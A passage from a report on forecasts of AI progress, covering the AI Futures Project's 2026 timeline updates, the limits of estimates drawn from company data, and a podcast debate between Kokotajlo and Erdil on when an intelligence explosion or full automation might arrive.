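| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

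The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods depend on information from the same company. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. But three of the four methods extrapolate a trend without requiring further feedback from automation, so the early dates don't depend entirely on an intelligence explosion.

The group's views have changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for an earlier milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. Such a surprising result is a reason to doubt the model, as the group does, but also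 some reason to doubt the measurement.

Other informed people expect slower progress. Ege Erdil and the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo debated the question in late November on a podcast by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop.
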